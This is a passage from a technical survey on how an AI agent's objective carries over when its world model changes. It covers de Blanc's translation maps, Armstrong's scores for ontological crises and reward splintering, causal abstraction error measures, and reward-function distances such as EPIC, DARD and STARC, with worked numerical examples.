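| Cell 3 | 0, 0, 1, 0 | 0, 0, 0.496, 1, 0 | 0, 0.134, 0.856, 0 | 14.4% |
| Right end | 0, 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 0.001, 1 | 0.1% |
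| Cell 2 or cell 3 | 0, 1, 1, 0 | 0, 1, 0.999, 1, 0 | 0, 0.985, 0.998, 0 | 1.5% |
| As far right as possible | 0, 1, 2, 3 | 0, 1, 1.495, 2, 3 | 0, 1.119, 1.857, 3 | 4.8% |

The goal de Blanc gave the agent is preserved almost perfectly, because the agent can see when it is at the right end and both maps match the ends with little uncertainty. The goal of being in cell 2 loses about 15%, most of which shifts to a neighboring cell. The goal of being in either of the middle cells loses little, because confusing the two doesn't affect whether the goal is met. The loss from the same pair of maps therefore depends on the goal, so no single percentage describes the translation.

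Round-trip recovery also depends on ψ, which the agent doesn't need for its new objective. Suppose we kept φ but let ψ send all of old cell 2 to new cell 2 and all of old cell 3 to new cell 4. The round trip would then recover every old goal exactly, although the pullbacks in the table would stay the same. De Blanc's method can't choose this ψ because no old cell would lead to new cell 3. The detour would therefore give zero probability to moves that end there, which carries an infinite penalty. Much of the 15% loss thus comes from how the method penalises bad predictions.

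### Why the fitted total does not measure goal change

With the printed maps, the quantity that de Blanc minimises is about 9.9 bits. It does not depend on the utility function, so it is the same for an agent that wants the right end and for one that wants cell 2. It is closer to a score for the change of model itself, which Stuart Armstrong later tried to define directly.

Much of the total comes from predictions around the middle of the corridor. A move left from new cell 3 always leads to new cell 2, but the detour through the old model gives this outcome a probability of only 35%. It gives 51% to new cell 1, because a step in a four-cell corridor covers more of the corridor than a step in a five-cell one. This error doesn't directly harm an agent whose goal is the right end, since the agent plans with the new model and uses the old one only to assign utilities. The total also counts every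 state equally, however often the agent visits it. Bisimulation metrics take the objective into account by comparing states' rewards as well as their futures.

The search also stops at local optima, and even the best of the ten runs was not quite at a minimum. The total falls to 9.8 bits if we remove the small leaks to new cell 1 and split old cell 2 between new cells 2 and 3 with probabilities 0.711 and 0.289, and do the mirror image for old cell 3. This hardly changes the pulled-back goals in the corridor, but in a larger model two local optima could assign very different utilities to the same state.

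De Blanc calls the method ad hoc. He assumes that the agent's sensors and actions never change, and leaves open what to do about new sensors, time steps of different lengths and continuous states. One commenter in the forum discussion thought it was premature to look for a specific algorithm when choosing an ontology raised so many hard philosophical problems.

Later research on robots doesn't assume that actions stay fixed. *Weakly Supervised Correspondence Learning* (Wang, Cao and colleagues, 2022) presents a method that learns to translate both states and actions between robots with different bodies, such as simulated runners with two and three legs. The method requires matched actions in matched states to lead to matched states. An earlier method checked this one step at a time, as de Blanc's does, and its small errors accumulated over longer sequences. Checking ten steps at once greatly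 reduced this error.

### Round trips that succeed with the wrong map

A simpler criterion would drop ψ, start from a new state, and compare the old state reached by predicting and then translating with the one reached by translating and then predicting. Zennaro and colleagues show that this one-way consistency is too weak. If one of the models has a single state, every prediction agrees and the error is zero, but that model contains no information. In de Blanc's setting, if O₀ had only one state, the pullback would give every new state the same utility.

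They therefore also define *interventional information loss*, which compares the detailed model's prediction with the one obtained by mapping to the coarse model, predicting there, and mapping back. This loss is never smaller than the one-way error. The second prediction has the same form as ψT₀ˣφ, except that the fitted ψ is replaced by a fixed formula that spreads probability evenly over merged states.

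The two criteria can select different maps, and which map is best depends on what the translation is for. In one simulation by Zennaro and colleagues, a detailed medical model gave a 68% probability of a car accident for non-smokers and 77% for smokers. When they replaced part of it with a coarse model, the map with the smallest information loss gave 43% and 68%, while the map with the best one-way consistency gave 26% and 34%. But the one-way map did better when the task needed only a coarse health index. It brought the two models within one percentage point of each other, while the information-loss map left gaps of 9 and 12 points.

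A translation can be wrong even if the round trip is perfect. For example, an agent might be able to flip a coin under an opaque cup or wait, but see only the cup. Its goal is for the coin to be heads up. Its new model also has two states, and flipping the coin switches from one to the other, while waiting leaves the state unchanged. De Blanc's total is exactly zero whether φ matches heads with new state 1 or new state 2. Both maps have perfect inverses, but one of them reverses the goal. Because the method must ignore labels, it can't prefer either map.

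The same problem arises in machine learning when researchers translate between two collections of data without knowing which items correspond. *Risk Bounds for Unsupervised Cross-Domain Mapping with IPMs* (2018) argues that a wrong map can pass a test based on the distribution of outputs and the round trip. Such a map shuffles the correct map's outputs with an invertible permutation that leaves their distribution unchanged, and the shuffle is undone on the way back. Matching the dynamics may not help either. Wang and colleagues give an example with two robots, each with two trajectories, in which a map can pair every trajectory with the wrong partner and still have zero error.

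Choosing between maps that fit equally well requires outside information. In the coin example, one look under the cup would be enough. In *Domain Transfer Becomes Identifiable via a Single Alignment*, Shrestha, Timilsina and colleagues (2026) prove that one correctly matched pair, drawn at random, can be enough to identify the true map with probability one. The theorem assumes that the true map is smooth and invertible, so it doesn't cover models that merge states. It also assumes that for each input coordinate, there is some group of output coordinates that have only that input in common. In practice, Shrestha and colleagues found that up to ten pairs usually gave sensible results for images of 128 × 128 pixels.

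### Translation between trained networks

A search may still find the right map even when a wrong one is possible. Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, translated between text embeddings, the lists of numbers with which different neural networks represent passages of text. Their system was trained without matched pairs. It learned by reducing round-trip errors while making its outputs resemble real embeddings and preserving the similarities between texts. On new texts from the same source as the training data, the nearest of 8,192 real embeddings to each translation was the correct one between 82% and 100% of the time, depending on the pair of networks. Real text evidently has fewer misleading symmetries than the example of the coin under a cup.

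The same maps did much worse on medical records. For one pair of networks, the share of correct matches fell from 84% to 1%, while the average cosine similarity between translations and their targets, where 1 means the same direction, fell only from 0.83 to 0.82. The translations still pointed in roughly the right direction but no longer distinguished one patient's record from another's. An objective that depended on those distinctions would have been lost, and the average similarity would not have revealed the loss. For another pair of networks, the share of correct matches still rounded to 100%.

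*Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) measures something very close to a pullback. A *probe* is a list of weights w that turns a language model's internal state h into a score w·h, such as how positive a review is. To use model A's probe in model B, researchers can fit a linear map M from B's states to A's and score each of B's states by w·(Mh). This is U∘φ, with the probe as U and M as φ. Sadeghi and Becker did this for truthfulness and positive sentiment in three language models from different developers, fitting the maps to neutral text with no labels for either concept.

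The measure is the probability that a probe ranks a random example with the concept above a random one without it, so a probe scores 0.5 by chance. The transferred probes kept 81–91% of the above-chance performance of the target model's own probes. They kept only 65–79% on another standard measure, which is how far apart the scores lie for examples with and without the concept. The percentage kept therefore depends on the measure, even with the same maps and data.

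Sadeghi and Becker also transferred *steering directions*, which researchers add to a model's internal state to push its behaviour towards a concept. Transferring a steering direction requires a map from A to B, because the direction is a change to the model's state rather than a score calculated from it. The transferred directions kept 44–93% of their effect, a smaller share than the corresponding probe kept in 11 of 12 cases. The fitted maps may cause part of this loss, but a translation may still be less useful for steering a model towards a concept than for recognising the concept.

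### The staircase objection

Even the right map can give a questionable objective when the new model is a refinement of the old one. Suppose the old model divides a line into positions 0 to 9, and U(x) = x, so the agent wants to be as far along as possible. The new model splits each old position into ten, giving positions 0 to 99. Then φ(x) is x/10 rounded down, and so is the pullback, which makes it constant within each old position. Moving from 89 to 90 raises utility by 1, but moving from 90 to 99 adds nothing. The agent has no reason to go past 90, although its designer probably wanted it to reach the end.

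A random φ can smooth out the steps, but the natural map on the line is deterministic, because every new position lies inside exactly one old position. In the corridor, φ is random because the middle cell straddles two old cells. When the goal is to be as far right as possible, the middle cell therefore gets a utility of 1.495, between its neighbours' 1 and 2.

Another option is a smoother utility function whose average over each group of ten new positions equals the old utility. The function x/10 − 0.45 meets this condition and rises steadily to the end of the line. The staircase and countless other functions also meet it, so someone has to supply a rule for choosing among them. The rule might be based on smoothness, symmetry or ease of computation. A smooth function suits an agent that wants to go as far as possible, but the staircase is right if the designer cared only about reaching the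 last tenth of the line. The old utility function doesn't determine which to use, because the old model couldn't represent the difference between these goals.

### Testing whether the best choice stays the same

Under a more permissive test, a change of model is acceptable if the best choices in the new model are still best when projected back onto the old one, even if the exact utilities differ. Both the staircase and the smooth function pass. With the staircase, the agent goes anywhere from 90 to 99, and with the smooth function it goes to 99. All of these are position 9 in the old model.

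The goal of being in cell 2 of the corridor also passes, despite its 15% loss, because one of the old best plans is still best in the new model. The agent has to move at every step and can stay put only by pushing against an end wall. In the old model, its best plans are therefore to alternate between cell 2 and either neighbour, and both average a utility of 0.5. The pullback breaks this tie by giving new cell 3 a utility of 0.503, so alternating between cells 2 and 3 averages about 0.75 in the new model, while alternating between cells 2 and 1 still averages 0.5.

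A test of choices can also reject a change that doesn't alter the goal. Suppose the agent wants to reach a room and believes that the left-hand passage is the shorter route. In its new model that passage is blocked, so it goes right. Its best choice has changed only because its beliefs have improved. We can avoid this error by comparing how the old and new utility functions rank outcomes instead of actions, but that again requires a map between the two models' states.

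## How can the size of a change of model be scored?

De Blanc's method scores how well two models predict each other, but only as a by-product of choosing translation maps. Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, tried to score the change directly. He wanted one number for the severity of an ontological crisis and a separate test of whether the agent's reward function survives it. Causality researchers have developed another score, which measures how much a coarse model's predictions differ from a detailed model's when someone intervenes in the system.

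### Generalised models

A *generalised model* is a pair M = (F, Q). F is a set of features, such as the pressure and temperature of a gas, and Q is a probability distribution over the *worlds* those features can describe. A world assigns values to the features, so it plays the role of a state.

Q alone encodes a model's laws. In one of Armstrong's examples, pressure P and volume V each take whole-number values from 1 to 4, in units where the ideal gas law is PV = T. Q assigns probability 1/16 to each of the 16 worlds that obey the law, and zero to any other combination, such as P = 2, V = 2 and T = 5.

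A *relation* r between two models is a list of pairs (w₀, w₁) of old and new worlds that could describe the same situation. One world can have several partners. For a set A of old worlds, r(A) is the set of all their partners in the new model, and for a set B of new worlds, r⁻¹(B) is the set of all their partners in the old one. The relation respects probability if, for every A and B,

Q₀(A) ≤ Q₁(r(A)) and Q₁(B) ≤ Q₀(r⁻¹(B)).

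Armstrong pictures probability flowing along the pairs. All the probability in A must flow into r(A), which may also receive probability from elsewhere, so r(A) must have at least as much probability as A. For example, suppose the new model describes only the temperature of the gas, and r pairs each of the 16 worlds with its temperature. Three worlds have T = 4, so both inequalities allow the new model to give T = 4 a probability of 3/16. If it gave 1/4, Q₁(B) would exceed Q₀(r⁻¹(B)) for B = {T = 4}, because the three old worlds have a total probability of only 3/16.

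Armstrong proves that whenever r respects probability, the two models are consistent descriptions of a single *underlying model*, which has the features of both. Its distribution Qᵣ assigns a probability to each pair in r, and adding up the probabilities of all pairs that contain a given world gives that world's probability under Q₀ or Q₁. If the two models are the ideal gas law and a model of bouncing atoms, each underlying world combines a pressure, volume and temperature with an arrangement of atoms that produces them. Qᵣ may not be unique. If each model has two equally likely worlds and r contains all four pairs, Qᵣ can give each pair probability 1/4, or give probability 1/2 to each of two pairs that share no world.

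The actual ideal gas law doesn't meet these conditions. It ignores differences between kinds of gas, so it only approximates the atomic model, and the relation that pairs each arrangement of atoms with the pressure, volume and temperature it produces doesn't respect probability exactly.

### Armstrong's score

For imperfect relations, Armstrong measures how much the two distributions would have to change before they fitted together:

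L(r) = min ( ‖Q₀ − Q₀′‖₁ + ‖Q₁ − Q₁′‖₁ ).

The minimum is over all pairs of distributions Q₀′ and Q₁′ for which r respects probability, and ‖·‖₁ is the sum of the absolute differences over all worlds. L(r) is zero exactly when r respects probability, and reversing r does not change it. If every world with positive probability in either model has a partner with positive probability in the other, L also obeys the triangle inequality, so the score for two successive changes is at most the sum of their separate scores, which De Blanc's total does not guarantee.

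Armstrong shows that, under the same condition, an underlying model can divide the inaccuracy between the old and new models in any proportion. It can match the old model exactly and differ from the new one by L(r), do the reverse, or differ from each by part of L(r).

A simpler formula makes L easier to compute. As long as every possible old world has a possible partner, the max-flow min-cut theorem implies that

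L(r) = 2 max [Q₀(A) − Q₁(r(A))],

where the maximum runs over all sets A of old worlds. L is then twice the worst violation of the first inequality, and lies between 0 and 2.

Armstrong often uses an example of Yudkowsky's about objects that are either red cubes or blue eggs. Suppose an agent's model has two features, colour and shape, and gives each kind of object a probability of 0.5. After the agent learns that blue cubes exist, its new model gives red cubes and blue eggs 0.49 each and blue cubes 0.02. The score for this change depends on which relation connects the two models.

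| Objects that r pairs | Set A with the largest shortfall | Q₀(A) | Q₁(r(A)) | L(r) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same colour and shape | Red cubes and blue eggs | 1 | 0.98 | 0.04 |
| Same colour | Red objects | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.02 |
| Same shape | Eggs | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.02 |
| All objects with all objects | All objects | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The last row would be zero for any two models, so a low score means little until someone has justified r. Pairing by colour treats a blue cube as a kind of blue egg, while pairing by shape treats it as a kind of red cube. L is the same for both pairings, so it gives no reason to prefer either.

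Armstrong lists four elements of an ontological crisis: the agent sees the world in a completely different way, its old and new models make similar predictions in ordinary situations, they make very different predictions in unusual ones, and they assign different probabilities to those unusual situations. L combines the last three, which concern predictions. It can be low because the models' predictions are similar in almost all situations or because the situations where they differ are improbable.

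L's formula contains only the relation and the probabilities, so L does not depend on how the new model describes the world. For example, a model could describe the same objects by their colour and by whether that colour is the traditional one for their shape. Every object would keep its probability and its partners, so L would stay the same.

To capture this missing element, Armstrong tentatively suggests measuring how strongly a model's features depend on each other. He uses the KL divergence D(Q‖Q_F), where Q_F treats the features as independent but keeps the distribution of each one. In the small gas model it is 3.08 bits. Applied to an underlying model, it might indicate how hard it is to express the old model in the new features. But Armstrong shows that adding a copy of temperature under another name raises the measure by another 3.08 bits, although the copy provides no new information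 about the gas.

L also does not distinguish a change of ontology from ordinary learning. If an agent with the original model sees that an object is a red cube, the probability it assigns to a red cube rises from 0.5 to 1. With each kind of object paired with itself, L is 1, 25 times the score for discovering blue cubes.

### Reward splintering

Armstrong treats the effect on the agent's goal separately. Let R be a reward function on the old model, and let q be a map from some of the new worlds onto the old ones. A *refactoring* of R is a reward function R* on the new model that equals the pullback of R wherever q is defined, so R*(w) = R(q(w)). R* can take any value on the new worlds that the old model doesn't cover.

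Before the agent knew about blue cubes, let its reward have been 1 for a red object and 0 for a blue one. In the new model, every function of the form

R* = α·[red] + β·[cube], with α + β = 1,

is a refactoring, where each bracket is 1 if the object has the property and 0 otherwise. All of these functions give a red cube 1 and a blue egg 0. They give a blue cube β, which could be anything.

*Reward splintering* occurs when the new model doesn't allow a unique natural refactoring. Armstrong's historical example is honour, which people once treated as a single thing but now divide into reputation, chastity, personal integrity, a code of conduct and much else. Someone who had told a machine to increase honour would now have to decide which of these to keep.

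The word "natural" is necessary because a reward for every red object except one particular new object would also fit all the old cases. Armstrong takes "natural" to mean roughly "simple", but he leaves simplicity undefined and acknowledges that his definition is full of caveats. He also points out that choosing temperature or divergence from a standard temperature as a new feature makes a big difference. A reward that is simple in one set of features can be complicated in another, so whether a reward has splintered depends partly on the representation.

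How an agent reinterprets its reward can depend on the order in which its model changes. If the model contains only colour when the agent first encounters blue cubes, the agent will extend its reward to red objects in general, and will keep doing so after it learns about shape. If it moves straight from the training examples to a model with both features, colour and shape explain the reward equally well. Armstrong therefore recommends that an agent compare each new model with the one it had in training, rather than with its most recent reinterpretation.

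He also proposes a score for splintering. Each candidate reward function Rᵢ gets a weight fᵢ = exp(−d(Rᵢ, R) − c(Rᵢ)), where d measures how badly it fits the labelled examples and c measures its complexity. If m(R) is the highest expected reward an agent could achieve under R, the score is

Σᵢ fᵢ m(Rᵢ) − m(Σᵢ fᵢRᵢ).

One score is the reward lost because a single policy has to serve all the candidate objectives. If "red" and "cube" are the only candidates, each with a weight of one half, an agent that can make a red cube satisfies both, so the score is zero even though the candidates disagree about blue cubes. An agent that can make only a blue cube or a red egg must choose between them, so the score is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. The score therefore measures a conflict the agent actually faces, but it requires a list of candidates and a measure of complexity.

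One score can be high while the other is low. Discovering blue cubes gives an L of at most 0.04, but an agent that can fill a warehouse with them has either fully achieved its goal or completely failed, depending on whether the goal was about shape or colour. Making blue cubes rarer in the model would lower L without narrowing this gap, because the agent's actions determine how many there will be. If the agent instead learns that 90% of objects are blue eggs and 10% are red cubes, pairing like with like gives an L of 0.8. The reward hasn't splintered, though, because all refactorings still agree on the reward for every object in the model.

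### Which relations should count?

Category theory studies mathematical structures through the transformations between them, called morphisms. Armstrong presented his models as a category whose morphisms are relations. A category theorist who later examined this work approved of describing a model only by its predictions, since two sets of equations that make the same predictions then count as the same model. The theorist's main objection was that Armstrong had not settled which relations should qualify as morphisms. Armstrong lists several conditions of varying strictness, but the theorist argued that none captures the kind of update we care about. For example, a Bayesian update rules out worlds and so violates all the conditions, though Armstrong can accommodate it by reading the relation backwards.

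The theorist also found a mismatch between r, under which two worlds either form a pair or don't, and Q, which can express any degree of likelihood. This mismatch is why the underlying model is not unique. When two models fundamentally disagree about part of the world, it is unclear what a pair means. The theorist suggested replacing the relation with a joint probability distribution over both models' features, with Q₀ and Q₁ as its marginals. This would make the strength of each pairing explicit, but someone would still have to choose the distribution. Some of Armstrong's conditions also refer to the probability of individual worlds, which is zero when features such as temperature vary continuously.

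### Comparing models under intervention

Two models can give the same probabilities to everything an observer sees but make different predictions about what would happen if someone acted. Suppose that in one model a low barometer needle causes storms, while in another low air pressure causes both the low needle and the storms. Each model gives a 30% probability to a low needle with a storm and 70% to a high needle without one. If we compare the models on only the needle and the storm, L is zero. But an agent that planned with the needle model would try to prevent storms by gluing the needle at "high", which in the pressure model would have no effect on storms. Armstrong's features can include the agent's actions, which would reveal the difference, but the definition of L doesn't require them to.

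*Causal abstraction* builds the comparison of actions into the definition. A causal model has an equation for each variable, and an intervention replaces one or more of these equations with fixed values. Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern (2019), in *Approximate Causal Abstraction*, compare a detailed model M_L with a coarse model M_H. Let τ map detailed states to coarse ones, let ω map detailed interventions to coarse ones, and let u be the background conditions. The error is

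d_τ(M_L, M_H) = min max d_H( τ(M_L(u, i)), M_H(τ_U(u), ω(i)) ).

The maximum runs over all allowed interventions i and all background conditions u. The distance between coarse states is d_H. The minimum runs over τ_U, the ways of matching background conditions between the models. If the detailed model is the new one, τ serves as the translation map φ.

Beckers and colleagues illustrate this with El Niño. The detailed model contains wind speeds and sea temperatures across a grid of the equatorial Pacific, and the coarse model has one variable for the wind pattern and one for the temperature pattern. After setting the winds, we can either calculate the temperatures in detail and summarise them, or summarise the winds and predict the temperature pattern with the coarse model. The error is the largest gap between the two answers.

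The size of that gap depends on d_H, which Beckers and colleagues let the user choose. In their example, a researcher who doesn't care about predictions of gender can give that variable a weight of zero, while another might ignore height. The score therefore depends on a prior judgement about what matters. An agent could use differences in utility as d_H, if its utility depends only on the coarse state. If the error were at most ε, an agent that chose the action the coarse model rates highest would lose at most 2ε in utility, because the model could overrate that action by ε and underrate the best one by ε.

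### Coarse actions with several meanings

A coarse intervention often corresponds to several detailed ones. *Causally Abstracted Multi-armed Bandits* (Zennaro, Bishop and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which the detailed model has three doses of a treatment, 0, 1 and 2, and the coarse model only distinguishes treated from untreated. If dose 1 lowers blood pressure by 4 points and dose 2 by 8, no single prediction for "treated" can match both. A prediction of 6 has the smallest worst-case error, 2 points. Xia and Bareinboim (2025) argue in *Causal Abstraction Inference under Lossy Representations* that most exact definitions of causal abstraction aren't well defined in such cases, and they propose a generalisation, projected abstractions, to cover them.

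The worst case may also be irrelevant in practice. Someone could set a room to 70°F by superheating one corner and freezing the rest, but a heater with a fan won't do this. Beckers and colleagues therefore define a version of the error that weights each detailed intervention by how likely someone is to use it to carry out the coarse one. If doctors give dose 2 to 90% of treated patients, a coarse model that predicts a fall of 8 points has an expected error of only 0.4. *Compositional Abstraction Error and a Category of Causal Models* (2021) uses the same idea, because it may be impossible to raise a gas's temperature by giving a single molecule a very high speed. *Distributionally Robust Causal Abstractions* (2025) combines errors over a chosen set of environments as well as interventions.

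These weights describe how people have acted so far. A capable agent may find detailed interventions that nobody has used before, and the old weights provide little information about the error for those interventions.

### Testing the scores

Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues (2026), in *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems*, tested whether such scores can separate good coarse models from bad ones. They paired each of ten simulated systems, including a gas of interacting particles and a microprocessor, with a coarse model known to be valid and with deliberately broken versions. Of the more than thirty scores they compared, only those based on interventions reliably separated valid models from broken ones, while those based on observed outputs, information content or sensitivity to inputs did not.

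Their own score, the Causal Abstraction Error, averages the disagreement over a sample of interventions. It also disturbs the detailed variables that the coarse model leaves out, to check that they make no difference. This score detected all six of the subtle faults that Méloux and colleagues designed, while versions that did not disturb the omitted variables missed two. About 30 interventions were enough to detect a broken model in most systems, though the gas system needed more.

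Rare errors take longer to find. One broken model of a sorting program gave a wrong answer only when the first item in the list was the smallest, which happens in one of every ℓ lists of length ℓ. Detecting this with 95% reliability took roughly 2.5ℓ interventions, or about 38 for a list of 15 items. An average also makes rare errors look small. A coarse model that is completely wrong about one intervention in a thousand has an average error of 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1. But an agent that picks the action with the highest predicted reward may choose that intervention if the error raises its predicted reward.

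All of these scores evaluate a map that someone has already supplied. *Multi-Level Causal Embeddings* (2026) notes that one common definition allows any map that covers all the coarse states, even if the models then disagree badly, and the error measures that disagreement. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that a sufficiently complicated, contrived map could still pass their test.

### Exact models and different choices

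Even an error of zero doesn't guarantee that the best action stays the same. Zennaro, Bishop and colleagues prove this for an agent that repeatedly chooses among actions and receives a reward each time. One of their counterexamples swaps the labels of both the treatments and the outcomes, much like the coin under the cup. They consider such symmetry unlikely in practice, and requiring τ to preserve the order of rewards rules out the swap. But the best action can still change under that requirement, because a coarse model can keep the order of rewards and change their sizes.

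Suppose action a gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.6 and 0 otherwise, while action b always gives 0.5, so a is better on average. Suppose also that the coarse model represents a reward of 0.5 as 0.9 and leaves 0 and 1 unchanged. The model predicts exactly how often each outcome follows each action, so its causal error is zero. But b now appears to be worth 0.9 and a 0.6, so an agent that uses these values will choose b.

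Conversely, a coarse model that predicts every reward 0.4 too low has a causal error of 0.4 but ranks the actions correctly.

Zennaro and colleagues therefore measure two errors. The causal error e measures how far the coarse model's predictions are from the detailed model's after translation. The *reward discrepancy* s measures how much the translation itself changes the rewards, using the largest distance between the distributions of rewards before and after translation. An action's expected reward differs between the two models by at most e + s. In the example with actions a and b, e = 0 and s = 0.4, and the coarse model overvalues b by exactly 0.4.

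Dyer, Bishop and colleagues (2025), in *Using causal abstractions to accelerate decision-making in complex bandit problems*, use the two errors to decide which actions are worth testing in a resource-intensive model. They prove that the value of the best detailed action's coarse counterpart is within 2(e + s) of the value of the best coarse action, so an agent can discard any action that falls short by more than this margin. In the example the margin is 0.8, so the agent correctly keeps action a but cannot discard the other action.

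Dyer and colleagues tested the method on simulated epidemics, where the agent had to choose a community to lock down. Twenty trials in a coarse simulator reduced the regret over 100 trials in a detailed one when the margin was small enough. A small margin was safe here because the best coarse choice happened to correspond to the best detailed one. The guarantee requires a margin of 2(e + s), which Dyer and colleagues acknowledge may be unknown.

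## When do two reward functions over the same states count as different?

A coarse model that predicts every reward 0.4 too low can still rank the actions correctly, so two reward functions with different numbers can express the same objective. The same issue arises after a designer chooses a translation map. The pullback and any other candidate for the new objective are then functions of the same states, and we can ask how far apart they are.

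The best-developed distances come from reward learning, in which a machine infers a reward function from human demonstrations or judgements. To judge how close the learned function is to the true one, researchers often train an agent on it and score the agent's behaviour with the true function. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) points out that the agent may do badly only because its training failed, or do well only because the test was easy. For example, suppose a user prefers A to B and B to C, but the machine has learned that A is best and C is better than B. The agent goes to A and passes the test. If A later becomes unreachable, the agent goes to C, the outcome the user likes least.

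### Why subtraction fails

A reward function assigns a number to each transition (s, a, s′), so we can treat it as a vector. Its norm ‖R‖₂ is the square root of the sum of its squared entries, and the Euclidean distance between two reward functions is ‖R₁ − R₂‖₂.

If a designer multiplies a reward function R by 100, the Euclidean distance between the old and new functions is 99‖R‖₂. But every policy's return is multiplied by 100, so the ranking of policies stays the same. The functions 0.01R and −0.01R are only 0.02‖R‖₂ apart, yet the best policy under one is the worst under the other. Skalse and colleagues note that changing the multipliers can make the first distance arbitrarily large and the second arbitrarily small.

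### Changes that preserve the policy ordering

Multiplying a reward function by a positive constant is called *positive scaling*. Two other kinds of change also leave the ranking of policies alone.

*Potential shaping* adds a term that depends on where a transition starts and ends:

R₂(s, a, s′) = R₁(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where the potential Φ can be any function of the state. Suppose γ = 0.9 and Φ is 10 in one room and 0 elsewhere. Entering the room then earns an extra 9, and leaving it costs 10. If the agent leaves one step after entering, discounting reduces the cost to 9, and the visit earns nothing overall. Over an endless run, all the extra terms cancel except −Φ(s₀), where s₀ is the starting state. The agent's choices don't affect where it starts, so every policy's expected return changes by the same amount. Adding a constant c to every reward is a special case, with Φ = −c/(1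 − γ) everywhere.

*Redistribution over next states* changes the rewards for the possible results of an action but keeps their average:

E[R₁(s, a, S′)] = E[R₂(s, a, S′)], with S′ drawn from τ(· | s, a).

Suppose a fair coin lands heads or tails at every step, whatever the agent does, and the agent can bet or pass. Passing gives a reward of 0. Under R₁, betting gives 1 on either result. Under R₂, it gives 201 on heads and −199 on tails. The expected reward of a bet is 1 under both, so R₁ and R₂ rank all policies the same way. Changing R₁ into R₂ is an example of redistribution, which changes the rewards for different next states but keeps the expected reward of each action in each state the same. Redistribution can also change the reward of an impossible transition by any amount.

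Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that in an environment with finitely many states and actions, two reward functions have the same policy ordering if and only if some combination of positive scaling, potential shaping and redistribution turns one into the other. Shaping depends on the discount factor γ and redistribution depends on the transition probabilities τ, so two reward functions can be equivalent in one environment and different in another.

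Skalse and Abate also describe the larger set of changes that preserve the optimal policies but not necessarily the ranking of the others. That standard is too weak for an agent whose options may change. As long as A is available, the machine that ranks C above B would meet it.

### EPIC

Gleave and colleagues proposed *Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison* (EPIC), the first distance that ignores harmless changes and needs no training. EPIC is a pseudometric, meaning that it is symmetric and obeys the triangle inequality but can be zero between two different functions.

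The first step is to put each reward function into a standard form. The user chooses a distribution over states and another over actions, then draws S and S′ independently from the first and A from the second. The standard form is

C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)].

The formula removes shaping. A potential Φ lowers both the reward of a transition out of s and the average reward for leaving s by Φ(s), so subtracting that average cancels the effect. The terms for s′ cancel in the same way, and the last term removes any constant.

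EPIC then draws transitions from a *coverage distribution* and computes the correlation ρ between the two standardised rewards on those transitions. It converts ρ into the *Pearson distance*, √((1 − ρ)/2), which is 0 if the rewards are perfectly correlated, 0.71 if they are uncorrelated and 1 if they are perfectly opposed. Because correlation ignores scale, this step removes differences in scale as well as measuring distance. Skalse and colleagues show that if the coverage distribution matches the distributions in the first step, the Pearson distance is half the plain distance between the standardised functions after each is divided by its length.

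The transition probabilities do not appear in EPIC, and Gleave and colleagues use this to prove a bound that holds in any environment with the same states, actions and discount factor. If an agent follows the best policy for R_B when the true reward function is R_A, its regret is at most

16K‖R_A‖₂ D / (1 − γ),

where D is the EPIC distance. K measures how badly the coverage distribution underrepresents the transitions that the two optimal policies make. With uniform coverage, K could be as large as the number of possible transitions, which is 4,096 for 32 states and 4 actions. If rewards lie between −1 and 1 and ‖R_A‖₂ = 1, the bound then rules nothing out unless D is below about 0.00003. A better choice of coverage makes K smaller, but the main content of the theorem is that regret goes to zero as the distance does.

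The EPIC distance can also be large when two reward functions rank all policies the same way. Adapting an example from Skalse and colleagues, suppose a lamp is on or off and an agent can press a button or wait. Under R₁, pressing the button while the lamp is off gives a reward of 1 if the lamp is off afterwards and 0.1 if it is on. R₂ swaps these two values, and both functions give zero reward for everything else. Since both give positive reward only for pressing the button while the lamp is off, they rank all policies the same way whatever the button does. With γ = 0.9 and uniform distributions, the EPIC distance is 0.70, about the same as for uncorrelated rewards.

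The opposite error, in which EPIC gives a distance close to zero although the best policy under one function is the worst under the other, is more dangerous. This can happen when the two functions share large rewards on transitions that never occur and have small, opposite rewards on those that do. The regret bound still holds, because it scales with ‖R_A‖₂, which includes the large rewards that no agent can collect. Skalse and colleagues argue that regret should instead be compared with the range of returns a policy could earn.

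### Bringing in the environment

*Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues, 2022) raises a practical objection to EPIC's use of impossible transitions. A home robot never teleports across a room, so a reward function learned from its experience will give an arbitrary value to teleporting. EPIC's averages include many such values.

Their alternative, the *Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance* (DARD), draws next states from the environment's transition probabilities. S′ follows s, and S″ follows s′:

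C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S″) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S′, A, S″)].

The second step again computes the Pearson distance. In simulations of multi-agent navigation and a robot arm, DARD predicted the performance of policies trained on learned rewards much better than EPIC did. But the last term pairs a state that follows s with one that follows s′, and there may be no action that leads from the first to the second. In a counterexample by Skalse and colleagues, the agent moves through three states in a fixed cycle and earns nothing under either reward function. The functions differ only on impossible transitions, yet their DARD distance is positive. Wulfe and colleagues did not derive a regret bound for DARD.

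Skalse and colleagues' own proposal is a family of distances called STARC, for *Standardised Reward Comparison*. Its standard form removes redistribution as well as shaping. One way to compute it starts from any fixed policy π, such as acting at random. Let V(s) be the expected return of π from state s under R. Then

c(R)(s, a, s′) = E[R(s, a, S′) − V(s) + γV(S′)], with S′ drawn from τ(· | s, a).

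Averaging over S′ removes redistribution, and using V as a potential removes shaping. This way of standardising is called *Value-Adjusted Levelling* (VAL). The next step divides each standardised function by its length, which removes scaling. The last step measures the distance between the two results. STARC metrics differ in how they standardise and in how they measure length and distance. The two lamp functions become multiples of each other after the first step, so any STARC distance between them is zero.

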